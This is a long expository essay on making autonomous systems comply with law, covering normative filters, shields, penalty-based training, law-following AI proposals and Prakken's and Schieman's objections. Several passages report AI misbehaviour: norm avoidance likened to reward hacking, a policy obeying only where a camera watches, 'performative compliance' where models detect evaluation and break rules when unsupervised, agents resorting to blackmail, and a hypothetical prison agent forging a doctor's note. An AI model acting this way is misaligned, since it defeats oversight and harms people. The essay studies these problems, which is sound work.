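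The prover was fast enough at this scale. On a laptop, with rarely more than 50 rules in play, it took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at worst. A full traffic code would be larger, and a car has to act quickly. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes how to build a "normative filter", a function that the machine can use instead of running the prover at every step.

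The supervisor needs only a way to label each state with the facts that hold in it, not a model of how the world will develop. That makes it easy to attach to a new machine, and engineers can change the norms while it is running. But it also means that the supervisor checks only one step.

### Why one step is not enough

Dutch law forbids drivers to block a junction. Suppose a car arrives at a green light and the road on the far side is full. The filter checks the action "enter the junction" and allows it, because a moving car isn't blocking anything yet. Two seconds later, the car is stuck in the middle, with cars in front and behind. It can either stay where it is, which blocks the junction, or hit another car. The filter applied the rule correctly each time but still let the car get into a position where every option breaks the law.

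The rule on railway crossings avoids this problem. As Prakken summarises it, road users may enter a crossing if they can continue directly and leave it completely free. Because the drafters built the look-ahead into the rule, checking the next step is enough. Engineers have to add the look-ahead themselves for ordinary junctions.

The stopping rule has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose the clear distance is 70 metres on a straight road and drops to 50 at the start of a bend. A speed of 25 m/s is lawful only until the bend begins. A filter that checks only the present will start braking there, and the car will be in breach for at least half a second. To enter the bend at 21.7 m/s, the car has to start braking about 13 metres earlier, which requires advance information about the bend.

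There is a general method for this. Start with all the states that the machine could be in. Delete every state in which C(s) is empty. Then delete every state in which each lawful action could lead to a deleted state. Keep going until there is nothing more to delete, and call the states that remain W. The permitted set with look-ahead is

C_W(s) = { a ∈ C(s) : every state that a could lead to is in W }

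In the junction example, the first round deletes the state "inside the junction, exit full" because no lawful action exists there. The state "at the line, exit full" remains because the car can lawfully wait. Entering the junction from there would lead to a deleted state, so C_W contains only waiting, and the car stays behind the line even when the light is green.

Suppose the exit has one free space. If the engineers' model includes the possibility that another car takes it from a side road while ours is crossing, entering might still lead to the deleted state, so the filter makes our car wait. At a busy junction, it could wait for a very long time. If the model rules out cars from the side road, the filter lets our car enter, even though the law is the same.

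### Shielding

Alshiekh and colleagues turned this method into a filter with a proof. They treat the problem as a game in which, at each turn, the surroundings produce an observation and the machine picks an action. The machine wins if it never enters an unsafe state. W, which they call the winning region, is the set of states from which the machine can win however the surroundings behave. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, when no sensor could yet detect anything wrong.

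The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. "G" in front of a statement means that it holds at every step, and "X" means that it holds at the next one. "Never be stationary inside a junction" becomes G ¬(stationary ∧ in junction). The method accepts only rules of the form "something bad never happens", where any violation occurs at a definite moment. It accepts "Deliver the parcel within ten minutes", because the robot has failed if it hasn't delivered the parcel by then, but not "Deliver the parcel eventually", because the robot could always still deliver it later. Since these rules can't require eventual progress, a shield with only the junction rule would allow a car to stop outside a junction and never move again.

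One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds, so the shield has to track recent switches as well as the water level.

The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres, so from 93 the level could reach 99, and from anything much higher the tank might overflow before the valve could close again. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because once closed the valve must stay closed for three seconds, in which the tank could lose 3 litres. Both limits are derived from the rules and the flow rates rather than written into the rules. The game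 used to derive them has 602 states.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, as long as the surroundings behave within the model, a shield of this kind keeps the machine from ever breaking the rule and always leaves it at least one action. There is always an action left because every state in W has, by definition, an action that leads back into W. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the machine did afterwards.

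The proof doesn't depend on how the policy learns or what it has learned, and this is the strongest argument for an external filter in this literature. The proof does depend on the model, which can be crude and can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule. The tank's shield, for example, uses no information about the heater. But the model must include everything the surroundings might do that could affect the rule. If rain can get into the tank and the model leaves it out, the number 93 is wrong. The machine must also start inside W, because a shield can't save a car that is already halfway over the cliff when it is switched on.

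In the game, the machine wins whenever the world departs from the model, because the designers promised safety only in surroundings that fit the model. In the tank example, they merge all these cases into a single "paradise state", from which the machine cannot lose. Since every action from there leads to a winning state, a shield built strictly this way would permit every action just when its model had turned out to be wrong. A cautious engineer would add an alarm and a fallback for that case.

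The shield and the supervisor each cover a gap in the other. The supervisor handles exceptions and rules that apply only after a violation. Neufeld and colleagues argue that temporal logic cannot express these properly. The shield looks ahead, which the supervisor does not do. In principle, engineers could combine the two by using defeasible rules to work out C(s) for every state and then running the deletion procedure on the result. But they would have to supply a model of the surroundings, and much of the supervisor's appeal is that it works without one.

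### When no lawful action is left

Sometimes the permitted set appears empty only because the filter's code doesn't rank the rules. Suppose a police officer orders a car to stop in the middle of a junction. One article of Dutch law forbids blocking the junction, and another requires the driver to obey. A third settles the conflict by giving the officer's instructions priority over traffic signs and rules. Prakken suggests that software could convert such priorities into explicit exceptions in advance, such as "do not block a junction unless an officer tells you to stop there". Stopping is then the one action the filter permits.

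In other cases, the set really is empty, as it is for the car in the blocked junction. Vegan Pac-Man has no compliant move when he is in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side, or in a dead end with a ghost at the opening. Standing still doesn't help, since a ghost might walk into him. Neufeld and colleagues prove that these are the only two such kinds of position in their maze.

A fallback chosen in advance works only if it is acceptable in nearly every state. Arkin's robot has such a fallback, at least for prohibitions, because it can always hold its fire. A car does not, because even stopping is an offence in the junction.

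Without such an action, the filter has to rank violations. The normative supervisor supposes, for each possible action, that the action is obligatory, and then counts how many norms apply and how many it overrides:

score = norms applied − norms defeated

The actions with the highest score go to the policy, which picks among them by value as usual. The researchers took the idea from a principle discussed by the seventh-century Indian philosopher Kumārila: when commands in the Vedas conflict, prefer the one that conflicts with the fewest others.

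Counting violated norms is easy to compute, but it is hard to defend as law because it ignores how serious each violation is. Suppose a delivery robot in a blocked junction can either stay put or force its way past a pedestrian, and each action breaks one norm. If the scores are equal, both actions go to the policy, which selects the one that delivers the groceries sooner. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) holds instead that the agent should minimise the severity of its violations. This is surely right, but somebody has to assign the severities. Statutory penalties would give a rough scale, though legislators didn't set them for this purpose. A filter that weighs one harm against another also does some of the calculation of consequences that Lumbreras wanted to avoid by using a list of prohibitions.

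Some legal duties apply only after another rule has been broken. For example, a driver who breaks a rule and causes an accident then has a duty to stop. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. In their standard example, Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so while standing still. They then reran a position with one scared ghost directly to the east and another around a corner to the north-west. With the new rule, the supervisor recommended only stopping, because moving either way would now break two norms instead of one. A well-drafted code can therefore narrow the choice among violations without anyone assigning them numerical weights.

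The supervisor also saves a report of each forced violation, with the time and the positions of everything in the maze. In their first experiments, Neufeld and colleagues used these reports to find four places where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, and wrote a new norm against entering them when a ghost was near. This method relies on people to add look-ahead by hand after violations have happened, and they acknowledge that a workable rule won't always be possible. Such a rule can also easily be too broad. When they declared whole regions around the power pellets off limits, Pac-Man never ate a ghost and never won a game, because some of the food he needed was inside.

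## The case for putting the law inside the policy

All the filters described so far can work on a policy that contains no law. This makes a filter easy to add to a finished machine, but the machine then plans without regard to the rules, which the filter applies only at the last step. The 2017 proposal presents this separation purely as a benefit, because it keeps the filter out of reach of the machine's users and programmers. When the filter blocks an action, it alerts the programmer, but nothing in the design passes the reason back to the policy. The proposal doesn't discuss possible drawbacks of the separation, so the objections come from other sources.

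### What a policy misses

One drawback of a filter outside the policy is bad planning. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives the example of a self-driving car on a road that leads through private land, which the car may not enter. A filter that checks one step at a time stops the car at the boundary, so it has to turn back and find another way. If the boundary is six minutes down the road and the lawful route takes 14 minutes from the starting point, the filtered car's trip takes 26 minutes, including the drive back. The car will repeat this detour on later trips unless its policy changes.

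The best reply is that the car wastes time but doesn't trespass. Engineers can also reduce the waste without putting any law in the policy. They can train the policy with the filter on, so that it learns to give a lower value to a road that always ends in a U-turn, or they can mark the road as closed on the car's map. Marking the map works well for land, because its location is fixed. It works less well for a street that is closed to robots only during school hours, or only to those above a certain weight. Once the map contains all these conditions, the policy takes much of the traffic code as input, and the law is separate from the policy mostly in name.

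There is also nothing in the policy to discourage harmful actions that the filter's rules don't name. If the drafters banned blocking wheelchair ramps but forgot dropped kerbs, the delivery robot will stop at a dropped kerb whenever that saves a few seconds. A person who understood why ramps must be kept clear would know to keep dropped kerbs clear too.

Part of the reply is that the law, like the filter, generally permits what it doesn't forbid, so a perfectly law-abiding robot could also use the kerb if the law really allowed it. The objection is more serious when the law covers a case that the filter's code doesn't. For example, many legal systems impose a general duty to take reasonable care, which is hard to express in a list of coded prohibitions. A policy that could apply such a duty would have an advantage over the filter.

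But a policy that has learned the norms can also exploit gaps in them. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. In some of his test settings, the agent itself creates the condition under which the norm no longer applies. A robot that may use the road only when the pavement is blocked could learn to block the pavement.

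Another objection is that a filter can forbid actions but can't make the machine look for lawful ways to reach its goal. For ordinary goals, it doesn't need to. For example, a policy that is rewarded for deliveries will search for another route by itself if the filter gives it a set of lawful actions to choose from.

The reply is weaker for duties that take preparation, and for these the objection mostly stands. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) counts fulfilling positive legal obligations as part of designing agents to comply with the law. Suppose a shop's software agent has to file a yearly report on accidents involving the shop's robots. On most days, nothing the agent does is unlawful. On the last day for filing, the filter can rule out every action except filing the report, but by then the agent has no records to put in it. Look-ahead could in principle force the earlier steps, but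 somebody would have to model the whole process of preparing the report, and do the same for every other duty.

Finally, the policy and the filter may have different information about the situation. An officer might wave the robot across on red. If the policy's cameras pick up the officer but the filter receives only the colour of the light, the filter blocks a lawful action. Giving both components the same sensor data would prevent this, although a faulty camera would then mislead both.

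A separate filter can also help when it has information that the policy lacks. In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Pac-Man was allowed to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The learner's description of the maze counted nearby ghosts without recording their colours. A learner that was penalised for violations couldn't tell which ghosts it was allowed to eat, and it ate only 18 blue ghosts in a thousand games. An ordinary learner with the same description, working under a filter that did receive the colours, ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones. This result counts more for separation than against it, because training couldn't teach the policy a distinction that was missing from its inputs.

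### Penalties and limits

The simplest way to put a rule inside a policy is to subtract points for breaking it. Suppose breaking a rule gains the robot 5 points over its best lawful option, the penalty is 20 points, and the training system detects 20% of violations. Then:

expected penalty = 0.2 × 20 = 4

net gain from breaking the rule = 5 − 4 = 1

The policy learns to break the rule, even though the penalty is four times the gain. To prevent this, the designers would have to raise the penalty above 25 points or detect more than 25% of violations.

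Even that works only if detection is random. Suppose instead that one junction in five has a camera, and the training system detects every violation there and none anywhere else. The overall detection rate is still 20%, but the robot learns to wait at the junction with the camera and cross on red at the other four. Raising the penalty to a thousand points wouldn't change this. The policy can learn this behavior without a concept of a camera, as long as it can tell the junctions apart.

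A filter also works poorly when detection is poor. If it recognises only a random 20% of violations, the rest go through. Assuming that a blocked attempt carries no penalty, each attempt is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 points on average, so the policy has an incentive to keep trying. A large enough penalty would deter these attempts. When detection is nearly perfect, the filter does better because it stops the first violation, while a penalty has no effect until the learner has broken the rule and been penalised.

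Constrained optimisation replaces the fixed penalty with a limit on violations:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected violations ≤ d

A common method is to maximise the expected reward minus λ × (expected violations − d), where λ is the penalty per violation and d is the limit on expected violations. The algorithm raises λ while violations are above the limit and lowers it when they are below, so nobody has to guess the right penalty. With the numbers above and random detection, λ would rise to about 25, the point at which the penalty cancels the gain from breaking the rule.

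The designers still have to choose the limit d, and any value above zero permits some violations. If the limit is one detected violation per hundred trips and 20% of violations are detected, the robot can break the rule on five of those trips. The best policy will break it on the five where doing so gains the most. This may be a realistic description of the way many people drive, but it is an odd way to represent traffic law, which doesn't permit drivers to run a certain number of red lights.

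### A theorem prover as the judge

Both methods need something to decide when a violation has occurred. That is easy for a red light but much harder for a code full of definitions and exceptions. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Emery Neufeld solved this by putting the normative supervisor to a new use. The supervisor doesn't block anything during training. It checks each action the learner takes, and if its theorem prover can show that the norms forbid the action, the learner receives a penalty:

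R_N(s, a) = −1 if the norms forbid a in s, and 0 otherwise

For each action, the learner keeps an estimate of the usual expected score, Q_x, and another of the expected total of these penalties from now on, Q_N. It can combine them in two ways.

The first is to add them with a weight, w, and take the action with the highest Q_x + w × Q_N. For the delivery robot at the red light, crossing now has a score of 6 and a violation estimate of −1. Driving on to the next crossing has a score of 5 and, if the robot crosses there on green, a violation estimate of 0. With w = 0.5, crossing on red still has the higher total, 5.5 to 5. With w = 2, it has the lower total, 4 to 5. If the learner can find a policy that minimizes violations in every state, a large enough weight will make it do so.

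The second way ranks the two estimates. The learner keeps only the actions with the best Q_N, then picks the one with the best Q_x among those. The robot immediately rules out crossing on red and drives on.

Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are best at avoiding violations. If the penalty is −2 instead of −1, every Q_N doubles and their order stays the same. The ranking method therefore doesn't require guessing the right penalty. The weighted method still requires finding w, which is much the same problem, although there is an algorithm for it.

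Neufeld tested this on a grid of 15 squares with one ghost, training each learner for 9,000 games and testing it on 1,000. An ordinary learner ate 851 ghosts in the test games and scored 442 on average. Both penalised versions learned the same policy, eating 142 ghosts and scoring 434 on average. That is a large improvement for a small loss in score, but about one violation in every seven games is still a lot for a machine that is supposed to obey the law.

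In a larger maze, the learner had to approximate its estimates instead of storing one for every situation. Under the ranking method, Pac-Man never left his starting position, because he could not break a norm there. The weighted method let him play properly, and he ate only 34 ghosts in a thousand games, compared with 1,669 for an ordinary learner. Giving the law strict priority can easily make a machine useless if staying still is always lawful.

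The method also loses some of the detail in the norms. If a machine breaks a rule and one response is then legally preferable to another, the learner receives the same penalty for both, so it has no reason to choose the better one. And when a stronger norm overrides a weaker one, breaking the weaker one carries no penalty. Neufeld thinks this is right for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but it may be wrong if the machine caused the conflict. A learner that gets no penalty for creating its own emergency has an incentive to create one, which looks like a direct way to avoid norms.

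### Weighing legal preferences

Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, put the law in the control system itself. Their method comes from active inference, a theory from the life sciences in which an agent acts to bring about observations it prefers while avoiding ambiguous ones. For each possible plan, the agent calculates a quantity called expected free energy:

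G = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the true state of the world. The agent favours plans with a low G.

In the simulation, a self-driving car is in the left lane and can move to the right. It may cross a dashed line between the lanes but should stay in its lane if the line is full. A siren means the car needs to move over for an emergency vehicle. The law enters through preferences that depend on the context. The car mildly prefers the right lane in normal traffic, and prefers it much more strongly in an emergency. It also strongly prefers not to hear other drivers honk, and it expects them to honk if it crosses a full line.

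With a full line and no siren, the car stays in its lane. With a full line and a siren, it crosses despite the honking. The exception follows from the strengths of the preferences, so nobody had to write "do not cross a full line, except for an ambulance". The model also measures how confident the car is in its choice. Constant and colleagues suggest showing this confidence as a coloured light on the roof, so that other drivers at a junction can tell which car is about to go.

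The simulation is a proof of principle, and its designers chose the numbers to illustrate the idea. They built the model for this one task, and it doesn't learn from experience, although they say a future version could learn its numbers from how people behave. A more basic problem is that the car's obedience depends on the honks it expects, just as the robot's depended on the camera. If the car expected no honks, it would mildly prefer to cross the full line and have no reason not to.

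### Law-following AI

The methods so far turn the law into logical rules or numbers, but language models can also work from its text. Developers write down a principle, have a model judge which of two responses follows it better, and train the system towards that response. A legal rule could take the place of the principle. Kolt and colleagues would add legal reasoning, case-based methods and canons of construction, the standing rules courts use to interpret texts. A trained agent could also look up current statutes and cases, so the developer wouldn't have to retrain it every time the law changed.

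O'Keefe and colleagues build their proposal for law-following AI on these abilities. They want agents to have "a strong motivation to obey the law" in general, including laws nobody had in mind during training, rather than a few laws that programmers have translated into fixed code. However, they care most about central criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, see the strongest case for such agents in government, and would perhaps let an agent take some legal risk when the law is unclear.

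They contrast this agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to the person it works for and obeys the law only when obedience serves that person. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. The henchman is similar, but it considers what will happen to the person it works for. If breaking a rule gains that person 5 and the expected penalty is 4, the henchman breaks it.

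The alternative comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described an "internal point of view" from which people accept a rule as a guide to their conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues claim that developers can design an AI agent to act like someone with this point of view, though they don't claim that an agent can really have a point of view.

One of O'Keefe and colleagues' examples supports the internal approach better than they point out. An AI agent that runs a prison forges a doctor's note to punish a disrespectful prisoner. The note tells the pharmacist to stop the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. They use this case to show that the prisoner might have nobody to sue, but it is also a hard case for a filter. A doctor's note that stops a medicine can be lawful, and this one is unlawful because it is false. The policy has that information because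 it forged the note, but the filter may have no way to get it. Many offences depend on what the offender knew or intended, so this problem could be common.

An agent that reads the law still has to decide what an unclear law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to leave bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon out of its prediction, because those would change the outcome without making the action legal. The method is little help with rules that bind the government but are unlikely to reach a court.

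### Replies to the proposal

The main technical reply, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that O'Keefe and colleagues give no reason to think that law is easier to instil in an AI system than any other set of values. This seems correct. They call law a "tractable" target and cite its democratic legitimacy, but legitimacy doesn't make a system easier to train. They also concede that current techniques don't provide a strong guarantee and often fail in the most advanced models.

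The larger problem, according to the paper, is "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it when supervision weakens. The paper cites experiments in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour, and others in which agents resorted to blackmail and often overrode explicit prohibitions. If an agent can do this, passing a legal exam, or even a long series of practical tests, is weak evidence about how it will behave later, because a henchman would pass the same tests.

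*The Law-Following AI Framework* also presents a dilemma. An agent that follows the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to understand the purpose behind each rule, which requires the moral judgement that law was supposed to replace. The first half is convincing, but the second is overstated. Judges interpret purposes from texts, precedents and legislative history, and an agent could predict their conclusions without sharing their values or consulting its own. The agent would still need some moral judgement, but much less than if it had to work out what is right from scratch.

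The discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early informal post on the idea, included a simpler objection. It responded to the defence that the proposal needs only some defined set of rules, and that the set worth following is unlikely to be too small to matter. According to the objection, an AI that follows human preferences will obey a law anyway if the law is obviously good in all circumstances. But this assumes that the humans in question prefer to obey the law, and the henchman's principal doesn't.

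*Superintelligence and Law* considers future AI systems that are faster and smarter than today's. Training methods that already struggle may not scale to these systems, and laws written for humans may suit them badly. AI agents may also come to help make and enforce the law, and they could then change a rule instead of breaking it. A filter would be no safer if it took its rules from the law those agents help make.

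### Using both

Engineers can train a policy on the law and also put a filter after it. Neufeld did this in the small Pac-Man grid, using the theorem prover to assign penalties during training and to filter actions during the test games. The combination won 86% of its games and ate one ghost in a thousand games, whereas an ordinary learner under the same filter ate none but won fewer than half its games. Neufeld concludes that the two methods work best together, because the policy learns good lawful routes and the filter catches the avoidable violations that the policy still attempts.

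Alcaraz builds on this work with π-NoCCHIO, a design named after Pinocchio. The learner corresponds to Pinocchio, and the cricket who advises him corresponds to a set of advisors representing different stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. Each advisor gives arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation, and a component that reasons with explicit rules decides whether the norm applies. People can read the reasons for each of these decisions, though not the learner's policy.

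Both sides of the debate on law-following AI also want outside checks. *The Law-Following AI Framework* recommends monitoring agents after release and restricting what they can do. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a larger system can behave safely even if the model inside it is misaligned. They suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent not proven to follow the law, and that special chips could block such an agent from running. These measures filter whole agents instead of single actions, so they depend on the same tests that a henchman might pass.

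A combined design also doesn't provide two independent safeguards if both parts use the same rules. Neufeld's thousand games include a small example. Pac-Man ate one ghost, in the same kind of power-pellet collision that the supervisor had failed to prevent in the earlier experiments. The training signal would not have penalized the move either, because it relies on the same norms and facts. To catch a mistake like this, the engineers would need a second set of rules, preferably written by someone else.

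## The case that law cannot be applied as a filter

A second set of rules can catch the errors of the first only if somebody can write the law down as a list of checks, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone can. Prakken argues in *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law*, a position paper from 2016, that treating law as a set of written rules leaves out most of what is important in legal reasoning. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so they use general terms such as "duty of care", and somebody then has to judge how those terms apply. Computer scientists in the 1970s and 1980s could easily miss this and think that law would suit their software better than medicine did, because its rules were already in print.

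Some government offices successfully use software to apply the rules on social benefits and taxes. It reduces mistakes by officials who don't know all the regulations or get confused by them. But an official first describes the claimant's situation in legal terms and can overrule the result. A filter on a delivery robot has to work without an official to do either.

### Open texture

A legal term has open texture when nobody has settled in advance how it applies to new cases. In his study of Dutch traffic law, Prakken found less open texture than one might expect. Traffic is fairly simple and predictable compared with most of what the law covers, and drivers need precise rules to coordinate.

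The Netherlands has a traffic statute and, below it, a more detailed regulation. Prakken counts only three articles as genuinely open, all in the statute. Article 5 forbids behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, or could do so. Article 6 covers serious accidents that are somebody's fault, and Article 185 covers a car owner's liability to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation is mostly concrete but has some vague terms. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", may sound the horn only to avert danger, and must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that they cannot reasonably stop.

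The yellow light shows how engineers could handle a term like "reasonably". Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h, and takes half a second to react. It needs about 23 metres to stop if it brakes firmly, at 6 m/s², and about 40 metres if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s². If the light turns yellow when the car is 30 metres away, the car can stop, but whether it can reasonably stop depends on factors such as how closely the next car is following. A filter needs a number, so the engineers might choose a cutoff of 35 metres.

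According to Prakken, the number only has to give the car a policy that keeps it within the law, not capture the full meaning of the term. He suggests that industry and government could agree on such policies, perhaps drawing on the internal guidelines insurers use to settle liability between themselves.

This reply works well for the yellow light but much less well for Article 185. If a car hits a cyclist, the owner is liable unless the accident was due to force majeure, meaning circumstances beyond the driver's control. Dutch courts rarely accept this defence. A technical defect doesn't count, and unusual weather generally doesn't either. Drivers also have to anticipate other people's mistakes, and one court remarked that in a large city like Amsterdam it isn't unusual for cyclists to ride in the dark without lights. The care a driver must take therefore depends partly on local habits.

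Prakken reduces these cases to one instruction, which is to do everything reasonable to avoid collisions. He doubts that a machine could learn much more from them, because there are too few and they support different conclusions.

### Exceptions that nobody wrote

In the American case *Riggs v. Palmer*, a grandson killed his grandfather and claimed his inheritance. Inheritance law entitled him to it, but the court refused his claim on the grounds that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. The normative supervisor could apply this exception if somebody had written it down, but Prakken argues that logics of this kind cannot recognise that a rule needs a new exception. Adding "unless the heir would profit from his own wrongdoing" isn't enough, because the program also needs a rule that inheriting from someone you killed counts as profiting from wrongdoing.

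Prakken wrote this before modern language models existed, and they could probably make that connection. A filter could use one, but then it would no longer be a fixed list of rules, and nobody could prove in advance what it would permit.

Traffic law also has very general exceptions. In Dutch law, a driver may break a criminal rule if this is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. A car carrying a badly wounded passenger may therefore go through a red light if it can do so safely. The drafters of a filter could list this case, but they would also have to anticipate all the others. When they miss one, the filter blocks a lawful action. A blocked grocery robot usually just delivers late, but a wounded passenger in a blocked car could die.

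A strict filter would also make it harder for the law to gain new exceptions. A person can break a rule and argue afterwards that the situation justified it, and if the court agrees, other people can rely on the decision. If a filter blocks the action, no such case arises. Courts will keep getting traffic cases while humans still drive, but a task performed only by filtered machines would produce very few.

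### Conflicts between rules

Conflicts between rules are a much weaker objection, at least in traffic, because Dutch law ranks many of its rules. Traffic signs take priority over general rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, and traffic lights over signs about giving way. If two speed limits conflict, the lower one applies. The statute overrides the regulation, and a specific rule overrides a general one. Prakken considers the problem of reasoning with such priorities essentially solved.

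Drivers must normally keep right, but in a traffic jam on a motorway they don't have to stay in the right-hand lane. If a police officer directs them to a particular lane, they must use it whether or not there is a jam. A program needs only these three rules and their ranking to reach the right answer in every combination of these situations.

Prakken also found a conflict between rules that no ranking in the legislation settled. The general priority rules determine which of two cars goes first, but Article 54 requires a driver who is reversing, pulling out or changing lanes to give way to all other traffic. In 2002, the Dutch Supreme Court decided that Article 54 overrides the other priority rules. Adding this decision to a filter would take one line, but anyone writing the filter before 2002 would have had to guess which rule prevailed.

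Article 5 causes a more lasting difficulty. It forbids dangerous behaviour that no specific rule covers, and it also creates an exception to every rule in the regulation whenever following that rule would endanger or impede traffic. The exception clearly outranks the other rules, but whether it applies depends on the meaning of "danger" and "impede", so the program must still solve the problem of open texture.

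### The slow Google car

General criminal law consists mainly of prohibitions, but Prakken points out that traffic law mostly imposes obligations, because it specifies how people should behave in particular situations. Blocking forbidden actions is therefore not always enough to make a car drive lawfully.

Google once limited its self-driving cars to 25 mph in 35 mph zones for safety. Police in California stopped one that was driving at 24 mph with a long queue behind it. California law forbids driving so slowly as to "impede or block the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless the low speed is necessary for safety, because of a slope, or to comply with the law. A filter that contained only the speed limit would have approved 24 mph, and even 5 mph, although driving below the limit can also be unlawful.

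The drafters could add a minimum speed, but the right minimum depends on the traffic. A car travelling at 24 mph on an empty road impedes nobody. The drafters could instead forbid the car to stay below 30 mph when the road ahead is clear and more than five vehicles are waiting behind it. This is another compliance policy of the kind that Prakken recommends, and it might work quite well. A filter can therefore enforce this duty, provided that the drafters include the rule and the car's sensors also detect vehicles behind it.

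The case is a bigger problem for the fallback action, because the offence was slowing down, which is the obvious response when a car is unsure what to do. Prakken cites a 2014 report that a Google car might fall back on slow, very cautious driving at a four-way stop that was missing from its map. If it did this often enough on busy roads, the safety measure would lead to violations of Article 5.

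### From sensor data to legal categories

Some rules are clear to people but hard for a machine to apply. Dutch road users must not cut across military columns or motorised funeral processions, and drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty. Most people can easily recognise these situations, but a car has to identify them from camera images and distances. According to the same 2014 report, Google's cars detected pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels, so they could avoid hitting a police officer but could not tell that the officer was waving at them to stop.

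Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so that example is out of date. Rare categories are still difficult because false alarms can far outnumber real cases. Suppose one group of cars in 10,000 is a funeral procession, and a classifier recognises every procession but also mistakes 1% of ordinary groups for one. Out of 10,000 groups, it will flag the real procession and about 100 others, so a filter that relies on it will stop the car needlessly about 100 times for each correct stop. Engineers can make the classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss some processions.

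Unlike the others, this objection doesn't depend on any uncertainty in the law. Putting the law inside the policy wouldn't avoid the objection, since a law-abiding policy also has to recognise the procession.

### Why Prakken prefers guidance to government

Prakken thinks machines should be rule-guided, with the law as one factor among several. He reasons that people build a car to get from A to B, not to obey the law. On the way, it will meet situations where breaking a rule is socially acceptable, such as passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nothing is coming. In his 2016 paper, he adds the example of a pedestrian facing a red light at night with no traffic in sight. He thinks recognising these situations takes the same kind of reasoning as recognising a general legal exception, although the standard is social acceptance instead of law.

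This is a good argument against using a legal filter as the only guide to behaviour, but it does not show that the law cannot be applied as a filter. A robot that waits at an empty crossing all night is obeying the law correctly. Prakken himself says that even a rule-guided system has to specify what the law requires. He also thinks there is little danger that a law-abiding machine would ignore ethical reasons for breaking a rule, because the law usually has a general exception for them. The law does usually have one, but a filter has only the exceptions that somebody has coded.

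### Schieman's three difficulties

The objection is more serious for weapons. Arkin argued that military robots would be worth developing if they obeyed the laws of war better than soldiers do, even if they weren't perfect. In *LAWS and the Law* (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems), Schieman (2024) replies that soldiers who break these laws nearly always understand what the law requires, and that people underestimate how difficult such understanding is. He describes three difficulties but doesn't claim they are impossible to overcome.

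The law contains many different kinds of rules. Some are nearly as concrete as a computer command, while others are as abstract as "treat people with respect". Some permit actions and others restrict them. Rules also differ in where their authority comes from. The rules of chess bind only people who choose to play, while Schieman's mother could make him load the dishwasher because it was her house.

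This seems the least serious of his difficulties for a filter. A filter has to sort actions into permitted and blocked, which doesn't require a theory of why the law binds anyone. The logic in the normative supervisor already handles bans, duties and permissions together. Abstract rules are still hard to apply, but mainly because of the words in them.

Legal terms such as "reasonable" are subject to semantic variation. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is, this rule can be very restrictive or restrict hardly anything. Schieman also cites research that links everyday use of "reasonable" to social norms, which vary between communities.

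The drafters of a filter could choose a strict reading of the law, such as never firing when a civilian is within 500 metres. Since a weapon can nearly always hold its fire, this would prevent many violations. But an army might not want a weapon that its enemies could disable by standing near a village. With a looser reading, somebody has to make the judgement that Schieman is worried about.

Global reasoning means having to read each rule in light of other rules, past cases and context. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 manual interpreted this as a ban on assassination and on putting a price on an enemy's head, which nobody could work out from the sentence alone. However, the manual is also part of an answer to Schieman, because lawyers did the difficult reasoning in advance and wrote down more specific bans, which are much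 easier to put into a filter. Somebody would have to update the filter when the interpretation changed.

His example of medical vehicles is harder to answer. The 1949 Geneva Convention protects vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency operations, rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that seemed to be used for medical care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. The moral reason for protecting ambulances appears to cover an unmarked car carrying wounded people, but the legal protection doesn't. A filter would apply whatever balance the commanders had written into it and could not detect when that balance was wrong for a particular car.

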